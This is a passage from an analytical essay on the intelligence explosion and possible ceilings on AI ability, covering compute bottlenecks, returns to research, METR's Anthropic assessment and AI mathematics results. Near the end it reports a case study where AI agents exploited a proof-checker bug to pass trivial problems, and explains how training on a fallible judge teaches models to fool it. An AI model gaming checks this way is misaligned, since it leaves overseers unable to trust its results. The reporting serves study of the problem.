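The feedback loop depends on how much sooner the next improvement arrives, which we can measure in months without choosing a scale for intelligence. In Felten's equation, the exponent that determines whether growth accelerates falls towards zero as A rises. In Jones's growth model with AI doing all the research, an exponent of zero means the returns to research, r, are at most a half. The estimates of r from Cunningham and colleagues' figures were about 0.8 to 2.1. These estimates are rough, but they come from AI research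 itself, so they are better evidence about it than chess is.

### Ceilings differ from task to task

Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten showed a way to estimate how close a player is to it. Suppose a player chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and makes 50 moves a game. She plays about half her games without a mistake and should break even in those against a perfect opponent, so she scores at least 25% overall. That puts her at most about 200 Elo points below perfect play.

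Research by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested that perfect chess play would have a rating of around 3,600. The best programs were then at 3,400 to 3,500, so Felten expected progress to level off within a few years. His forecast looks about right, since the top programs now draw so often that tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced positions.

A chess rating of 3,600 is about 750 points above the best human players. By the Elo formula, a perfect player with that rating would score almost 99% against them. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly. How far the limit lies above human level therefore depends on the task, and nobody knows where the limit is for AI research.

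Davidson and Houlden quote a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would also be more capable, by about three times the gap between a median expert and a top one. To get this last figure, they assume that the median expert at a leading AI company ranks about 1,000th in the world and that the extra compute improves rank 100-million-fold. Measured in factors of ten, that improvement is 2.7 times the distance from 1,000th place to first.

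Like an Elo rating, this scale is logarithmic, so multiplying the input by a million adds fewer than three steps. The scale also assumes that steps stay the same size above the best human, where there is nobody to compare with. Genewein and colleagues think continued exponential growth in effective compute might bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything in between. They add that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, and that the large gains come from finding ways to search less.

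### Measures that can go to infinity

The choice of scale matters for METR's time horizon too. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the same step was about one and a quarter.

Ord's warning that an AI with an infinite horizon could still lack important abilities also applies to effective compute. Much recent progress relies on training with answers that a computer can check. In areas where answers can't be checked this way, an AI with unlimited effective compute might do no better than a person. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in that time. Even a very long horizon is therefore weak evidence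 about work that depends on years of experience in one organisation.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Elo and playing strength are similar, so a singularity in one means a singularity in the other. Time horizon and general ability may not be similar, in which case one could grow without limit while the other did not. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, in which a quantity became infinite at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

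*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a forum post, examines a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The model's parameter d is the ratio of the effort needed for each doubling of the time horizon to the effort needed for the previous one. If d is 0.92, each doubling takes 8% less effort than the last, so infinitely many doublings take only 12.5 times as much effort as the first. With the model's default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

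The argument for a d below 1 is that an AI able to do every human task at least 80% of the time would have an infinite horizon at that success rate. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The post objects that long tasks have many steps. If each step carries a chance ε of an error that the AI cannot recover from, the chance of completing n steps is

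(1 − ε)ⁿ

The chance of completing n steps without a fatal error goes to zero as n grows, so the horizon stays finite. With one fatal error per thousand steps, the chance of success falls to half after about 693 steps. The mathematics is right, but people make fatal errors too, so an AI with a finite horizon could still be more reliable than any human.

The post also points out that METR's longer tasks are harder. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, while an eight-hour one involves making a piece of trading software 30 times as fast. The time horizon therefore mixes reliability with the ability to find difficult solutions, and the two could level off at different heights.

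Outside competitive games, it may be hard to tell how far above human level an AI is. Manheim argues that even a grandmaster might be unable to tell whether a chess program was slightly or vastly better than people. We know the difference because chess programs play each other, but most kinds of work have no equivalent contest.

### The theoretical maximum

Universal AI, a mathematical theory that Marcus Hutter developed, gives an upper bound on intelligence. Its ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could describe and treats simpler ones as more likely. It updates these probabilities as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence:

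Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. AIXI by definition has the highest possible score with these weights, but a more specialised system can still beat it at a particular task.

The standard version of this measure caps the total reward in each environment at 1, so no agent can score above 1, however much computing power it has. Every intelligence explosion therefore has to level off on this scale because of how Legg and Hutter defined it. We can't infer from this how far above human level the maximum is. Nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or an AI system, and AIXI is impossible to compute.

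Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. They also acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may have little to do with usefulness in ours. The theory's most practical result is a limit on how quickly anything can learn from data, since even AIXI has to make observations before it can know what sort of world it is in.

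### Limits on any intelligence

The speed of light limits how large a single mind can usefully be. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so in a computer that surrounded the Sun at that distance, a signal would take over half an hour to reach the far side and return. Using all the Sun's energy would therefore probably mean running many separate minds, which weakens the link between Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude and the intelligence of any one system.

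Chaos limits prediction because small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If the errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends a forecast of the same quality by only about 40 days. An AI could influence some systems that it cannot predict, but Genewein and colleagues note that imperfect knowledge limits control as well.

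Some problems may need too much computation. If the only way to solve a puzzle with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a trillion times more computing power increases the largest solvable n by about 40, and all 32 orders of magnitude would increase it by about 106. But these limits usually describe the worst case, and approximate answers are often good enough. Many of the limits also rest on unproven assumptions. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have already produced candidate refutations of one such assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logic puzzles take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

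Logic sets stricter limits. No program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner can lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and would have to do experiments to learn about the world.

All these limits apply to people too, and none of them is a reason for AI to stop at human level. They are also too general to show what an advanced AI could achieve. Genewein and colleagues say it is hard to predict from these limits whether such an AI could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

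## What could slow the research loop early

AI research could slow down long before it reaches physical limits. Chan and colleagues list four things that might hold it back: discoveries get harder to make, experiments need scarce chips and data, some tasks may resist automation, and extra researchers cannot speed up some steps, such as long training runs. All four would slow progress without limiting how capable AI could eventually become.

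Suppose research effort never grows and each improvement makes the next one harder, so that

dA/dt = √A

If A starts at 1, its growth rate is 100% a year at first, 17% after ten years and 2% after a hundred. But A never stops growing, and it reaches 36 by year ten and about 2,600 by year 100. A brake can still amount to a ceiling in practice if the next improvement would take centuries, so a critic who relies on a brake has to say how strong it is.

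### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but only because the industry spent more and more on research. Harris, in a summary of Thorstad's paper, cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up this pace, known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the beginning. Chan and colleagues mention similar findings for agriculture and drug development.

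Whether the growing research effort behind Moore's law counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much progress it produced. Effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the technology, which puts the returns to research, r, at about 5. A feedback loop needs only an r above 1 to accelerate. But chips, like discoveries in physics, do not produce more researchers. The research workforce grew by only about 7% a year, so Moore's law never sped up.

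Automated researchers differ in this respect because a company can copy them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, then for each AI system the world can run today, it could run more AI systems than there are people. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even if software efficiency improved no faster than it does now.

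Copying AI researchers does not by itself overcome diminishing returns, because progress on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. But research effort would make a large one-off jump when AI took over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

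Jones's growth model shows how long that jump would keep progress above its old pace. The growth rate in the model is proportional to Eᵖ/A^β, where E is research effort. If effort rises to E times its old level and then stays there, growth falls back to its old rate once software has improved by a factor of

E^(p/β) = Eʳ

If effort jumps a thousandfold, software improves about 4,000-fold before that happens with an r of 1.2, and about 32-fold with an r of 0.5. To limit the improvement to tenfold, r would have to be about a third, which is below Davidson and Houlden's range. Diminishing returns alone are therefore unlikely to make the burst small, but they could if something else, such as a shortage of chips, also kept effort from rising a thousandfold.

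### Naam's argument from rising difficulty

Ramez Naam, whose criticism of METR's charts came up earlier, made a more drastic version of the argument in an older essay, *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. He argues that most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they get bigger, and that designing minds is probably one of them. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes Naam's essay and replies to it.

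The 70% comes from dividing √2 by 2, which assumes that a team can design only its own equal. But the team in the example has just built an AI twice as intelligent as itself. With double the team's ability, that AI can build something √2 times as intelligent as what the team built. This is 2.83 times the team's level, or 141% of the AI's own.

Naam's follow-up post starts from the more consistent assumption that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. He reports that almost every model with rising difficulty still levelled off. If difficulty grows as the kth power of intelligence, and each generation has the same time and chips, then

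xₙ₊₁ = 2 · xₙ^(1/k)

and the series approaches 2^(k/(k − 1)). It does level off whenever k is above 1, but the height varies enormously:

| How difficulty grows with intelligence x | Final level (the human team = 1) |
|---|---|
| x^1.1 | 2,048 |
| x^1.5 | 8 |
| x² | 4 |
| x³ | 2.8 |
| eˣ | 3.1 |

Naam is right that almost any disproportionate difficulty prevents a runaway in this model. But with an exponent of 1.1, the series still passes 100 times the team's level after ten generations. The result is reassuring only if the exponent is about 1.5 or more, and Naam has no measurement of it.

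The model also makes each generation design its successor from scratch. Real researchers build on earlier work. If effort accumulates instead, so that reaching intelligence x takes a total effort of xᵏ, then

dx/dt = x^(2 − k) / k

With squared difficulty, intelligence now rises linearly without limit. The ceiling of 4 came from the rule about starting again, and the difficulty only limits the pace. Exponential difficulty would still slow growth greatly, because intelligence would then grow roughly as the logarithm of time.

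Gwern's reply addresses Naam's use of computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The theory's limits usually describe the worst case, and approximate answers are often good enough. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Approximations are also useful in chemistry, Naam's own example, even though exact simulation is hopeless. Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, so two systems with the same scaling law can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude. Finally, Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, whereas a capable AI might obtain more.

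Gwern also notes that machines play chess and Go far better than people, even though both games are hard in the sense the theory describes. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the theory that AI cannot greatly surpass us. It doesn't show how quickly AI research itself gets harder, and the estimates of r are better evidence about that than either side's examples.

### Chips for experiments

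AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour grows 900-fold, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, but the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has 1/900 as much computing power for experiments. Research could then speed up far less than 900-fold.

Economists often describe such cases with a CES production function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution", and the elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on labour L and computing power for experiments C, both set to 1 at the start, research output is

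F = (½Cρ̂ + ½Lρ̂)^(1/ρ), where ρ̂ means "to the power ρ"

If ρ is positive, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is negative, the scarcer input limits the total. Holding C at 1 gives these speeds:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 240 | No limit |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
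| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the speed-up approaches a limit of (½)^(1/ρ). At a ρ of −0.2, this limit is 2⁵, or 32. At −1 it is 2, so even infinitely many researchers could only double the speed. With a weight of 0.7 on computing power instead of 0.5, the limit of 32 would fall to about 6.

The first column shows why ρ is hard to estimate from experience. Ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast when ρ is 0 and 2.8 times as fast when it is −0.2, a difference that would be easy to miss. But at 900 times the labour, the two speeds differ by a factor of three.

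Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it anyway. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. As computing power got cheaper compared with researchers' wages, they asked how far companies shifted towards using more of it per employee. The size of that shift gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to ρ by

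ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity above 1 makes ρ positive, and one below 1 makes it negative.

Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first counted raw computing power and gave a σ of 2.58. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, and with equal weights, 900 times the labour would speed research about 300-fold. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

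The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Each unit of computing power became much cheaper, but a near-full-size experiment became more expensive, even compared with wages. More efficient software doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the effective computing power for research and for the largest training runs by the same factor. Learning more from small experiments would help. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones, though it is unclear how reliable this remains at the largest scales.

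Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the version with experiments. The optimistic result is also less secure than it looks, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but a value below 1 limits the speed, although the limit is high, at about 300 times with equal weights. The estimate of 0.89 is also within about one standard error of 1.

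In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips unless discoveries get easier as software improves, which they find implausible. But they count only growth that keeps accelerating as an explosion, so a burst that fades is still possible.

### How long a burst could last

Erdil and Barnett expect a software explosion to last no more than about one order of magnitude, which would probably require something to limit research effort. If effort can rise to at most E times its old level, software improves by a factor of Eʳ before growth returns to its old rate. With an r of 1.2, a tenfold improvement corresponds to a limit of about 7 times the old level. In the CES example with unlimited labour, that means a ρ of about −0.36. A ρ of −0.2 would allow roughly a 64-fold improvement, and a ρ of −1 only about a 2.3-fold one.

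At that value of r, Erdil and Barnett's view requires only a moderately strong brake, well within the range of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates. A higher r would require a stronger brake. If r were 3, the brake would have to limit research effort to about 2.2 times its old level, which means a ρ of about −0.9. Erdil is the lead author of a 2024 survey that, according to Whitfill and Wu, found that returns might be high enough for an explosion if chips are not a bottleneck, though the evidence was mixed.

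A tenfold gain is about two years of software progress at the threefold yearly rate used earlier. Achieving that in a few months would be a striking acceleration, but would not by itself take AI from human level to the limits of physics. Progress would then continue at whatever pace the supply of chips allowed. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the output, so if labour is abundant, research effort grows as fast as computing power. If spending and computing power per dollar kept growing at the recent rates Genewein and colleagues report, research effort would grow nearly fourfold a year, slightly faster than it has lately.

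That conclusion relies on the version of the model that counts raw computing power. If every useful experiment has to be close to full size, and companies spend their new chips on ever larger AI models, the number of experiments might not grow. A company could stop enlarging its models, but Whitfill and Wu's data do not show how well research would go if it did.

### Tasks that still need people

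People may also become the scarce input. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work of research instantly, but people have to do the remaining tenth at their usual speed. Research can then go at most ten times as fast. If people's share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to 100 times. These limits assume the extreme case, in which work on one task can't replace work on another.

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did nothing else and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. But AI also assists with much of the remaining work, so the actual gain is probably larger. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of research debugging that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

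The limit that human-only tasks place on research can change as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, and assumes that each improvement in AI reduces the share only people can do. An explosion then depends partly on whether that share shrinks fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain, or on how much they will slow research. If people always had to do even 5% of the work, no improvement in the AI could make research more than 20 times as fast.

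### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad combines several of these obstacles into a general case for scepticism. He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that the evidence so far is weak. Easy discoveries run out, progress can be no faster than its slowest essential part, and money, energy and physics impose further limits. More computing power has also often brought surprisingly little improvement. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, without a proportional increase in computers' intelligence.

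Thorstad also criticises an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months, so it would be natural to expect faster doublings once AI increased that effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, and Bloom's 18-fold figure supports him. But the same figure implies an r of about 5 for chips, so correcting Bostrom's premise weakens his argument without reversing it.

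The comparison with transistors counts only against a research loop in which intelligence has to rise in proportion to hardware. A loop can also work by running more AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them becomes more intelligent.

One commenter on Harris's summary objected that standard models of economic growth predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most kinds of work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that it treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one. Thorstad objects that nobody has given a positive argument strong enough to overcome those reasons. This describes the burden of proof fairly, but growth models with measured inputs are an attempt to meet it.

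Another commenter replied that the supposed bottlenecks can often make up for one another. A company short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. A third asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman play in chess and Go, and what evidence short of an actual explosion would change Thorstad's mind. The reply about substitution is more useful because people can measure how far one input makes up for another. This is the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

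The defender also distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. Evidence that growth has jumped to a higher rate doesn't show that the rate is still rising, which matters for interpreting the most direct evidence now available.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed internal data on models, chips and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

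The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

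METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

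A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result, though she did not take part in the assessment:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the software part, that part has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.
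2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and ρ is 0, its speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold by now.

Anthropic's employees informally report about a twelvefold gain from its internal models. It is encouraging that this is close to Cotra's tenfold figure, but the real gain is probably lower than reported, as with the earlier survey, and Cotra's figure depends on her assumptions about the brakes. If she is roughly right, progress has doubled even though the brakes are already strong, since doubling it took a tenfold gain in labour.

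It is tempting to use this result to rule out the strongest chip bottleneck. At a ρ of −1, no amount of labour can more than double the speed of software research, whereas Cotra's starting estimate was 2.5 to 3 times. But that limit applies only when computing power for experiments is fixed, and Anthropic's was not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

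(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If labour and computing power for experiments both tripled, progress would be three times as fast, but tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain its result, but training compute is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

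METR's assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research substantially while people still do much of it, at least on tasks with clear answers. This counts against the view that the brakes would cancel the gains from the start. The assessment does not show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, the case the software-explosion models describe. One doubling also does not show that growth is accelerating in the defender's sense. If Anthropic's models were still improving at the same doubled rate a year later, despite much better AI researchers, that would suggest the brakes were offsetting each new gain. The company would still make two years' progress every year, but the pace would not show how far that progress could go.

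## Whether human data and human judges set a ceiling

Dependence on people is the only obstacle that could hold AI near human level in particular. Physical limits are far above what the human brain can do, and slow experiments could hold AI back at any level. Developers train today's leading models largely on what people have written, and people often decide which of a model's answers are good. A system might never become much better than people if it only copies them, or if they can no longer judge its work.

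Genewein and colleagues describe three ways that relying on human data and human judges might limit AI. Models may run out of human data, they may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed, and we may be unable to evaluate them once they surpass us.

### The data wall

Models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Researchers call the point where that text runs out the "data wall", and some estimates place it within this decade. Images and video might last longer, but people can't produce those fast enough to keep up either.

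A shortage of text limits how much a model can learn from people. Whether that limit is near human level is a separate question, because a model that learns from many people can outperform each of them. Suppose three doctors each make the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The share of cases in which at least two of them are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

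With 25 such doctors, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that learned from all 25 and always gave the most common answer would beat every one of them, despite having seen only human answers. The gain disappears where most doctors make the same mistake, because the model then repeats it. So a model trained on human data can outperform the individuals who produced it, but it isn't clear that it can exceed their combined knowledge.

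The data wall would stop progress near human level only if no other data could replace human text. The simplest substitute, a model's own unfiltered output, does fail, as sceptics of self-improvement point out. But a model can use extra computing power to improve its answer to a problem, and developers can train the next version on that answer. Models can also learn from simulations. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks, in which much of the difficulty came from other agents' behaviour. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the data wall could slow progress but need not stop it.

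The limit applies to a single model, and copies of that model would share its gaps. But a company could still run more copies, and a large group that tries things out and records the results produces new data much faster than one system does.

### How self-play gets past human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It started with only the rules and repeated a short loop:

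1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses those estimates to look ahead along the most promising lines. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games. The search then starts from better guesses.

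Leaving out a technical term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, π(a) is the probability assigned by the search and p(a) is the probability assigned by the network itself. Nothing in the formula refers to a human player.

DeepMind had already tested what human examples add, using AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. It trained a similar network on expert games, and that network predicted experts' moves better. But AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was the stronger player within a day. Learning to win, unlike learning to imitate experts, has no ceiling at expert level.

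Language models can learn in a similar way when a program can check their answers, which developers call training with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind more likely. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. The model can learn from even a rare success, so it can later solve problems that no human example showed it how to solve.

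This method works only if p is high enough for the model to succeed sometimes. At one in a trillion, it would almost never succeed. Human data gives the model a starting point, and training on easier problems can then raise its chances on harder ones. Retraining matters too. Genewein and colleagues note that giving today's models more time to think about a problem soon stops helping, whereas AlphaZero's gains built up because each round of search improved the network that guided the next.

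### The abstraction barrier

Scientists often have to invent new concepts, whereas chess players are given the board, the pieces and the rules. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because that takes an agent that experiences the physical world and connects symbols to it. If he is right, models trained on human writing would be limited to the concepts people have already put into words. He and his colleagues call this the abstraction barrier.

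They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models get, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton's time or later. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would have no calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If so, the recent rapid gains on benchmarks may show that models are mastering human knowledge, and the gains would slow once models had mastered it.

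The intuition is plausible, but the comparison overstates what people can do by reading alone. Nobody in 1650 could have worked out general relativity from a library either. It took many people more than two and a half centuries of building instruments, making measurements and correcting one another. A fairer test would let the model request experiments, see the results and train on them for many rounds. If it still only rearranged old concepts, that would be good evidence for the barrier.

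The barrier would cap ability near human level only if it remained after that kind of training. If experiments do let models form new concepts, the remaining limit is on speed. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI could propose new physical laws very quickly but would have to wait for chemical reactions and moving machinery to test them. Progress in fields that need such tests would then go at the pace of laboratory work, but it would not have to stop at any particular level.

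They suggest that the barrier might hold each system near human level while large groups of systems went far beyond it. That depends on why single systems fail to form new concepts. If success is merely unlikely for one system, a million systems have many more chances. If no system can form a new concept, as Lerchner's argument implies, adding more systems would not help. A large group could still use existing concepts to do far more than any human organisation.

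### The evaluation problem

Training also needs a way to tell better work from worse. Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the lack of a fast, general test that still works above human level.

People can often recognise work that they could not have produced. A beginner can see who won a chess game without understanding a single move, so human judges don't automatically impose a human ceiling. The trouble comes from errors in judging. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

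p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Chance that an attempt is correct (p) | Judge accepts 1 wrong answer in 100 | Judge accepts 1 wrong answer in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred is excellent on easy problems but nearly useless on very hard ones. Once correct answers become rarer than the judge's mistakes, most of the accepted answers are wrong, and training on them teaches the model to fool the judge. This raises f, so the real situation is worse than the table suggests. Progress then stalls at the level where the judge stops being reliable. For human judges, that could be somewhat above human level, but perhaps not far.

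More judges help only if their mistakes are independent. If two independent judges each accept one in a hundred wrong answers, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But if both judges find the same bad arguments convincing, the second will catch few of the errors the first missed.

A large group of AI systems also has this problem, and may make it worse, because the group searches harder for anything the judge will accept. Genewein and colleagues describe a recent case study by Paglieri and others, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

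So of the three, only the evaluation problem clearly applies to groups as well as single systems. It caps ability only where nobody can find a judge whose error rate falls as the problems get harder.

### A counterexample that people had missed

Mathematics has such judges, and in 2026 it became the best test of whether AI stops near human level. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a suitable square grid gives slightly more than n such pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero.

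Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a simpler version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* gives an explicit value for ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any positive value, however small, refutes the conjecture.

OpenAI's staff gave the model the problem, and it produced the mathematics in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. Will Sawin, one of the nine, simplified the construction by using a single prime where the model had used many. Otherwise, people contributed only the existing literature. The proof uses techniques that number theorists had developed for other purposes, and it extends Erdős's own grid to richer systems of numbers.

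Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says people had missed the disproof because finding it required three things of one person. They had to spend serious time trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, expect that generalising the grid would help, and know enough of a distant field to complete the proof. He credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, but notes that the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. This fits Lerchner's suspicion that models are superhuman mainly in speed and memory.

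Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes a way to measure the difference. Take the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, and let k be its length in bits. An expert without the hint could try every possible one, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to finish once the right hint is found. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are short. They begin with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it". He suspects that some celebrated human proofs would need much longer ones.

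As with the exponentially hard puzzles earlier, speed alone helps little. A machine that searches a million times faster than a person can find proofs whose hints are only about 20 bits longer. Finding proofs with much longer hints takes better guesses about where to look. If AI could find only proofs with short hints, its insight would be capped at the human level, even if it kept outdoing people at patient search. But in May Gowers was betting that progress was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected.

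### The Riemann hypothesis

Six months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

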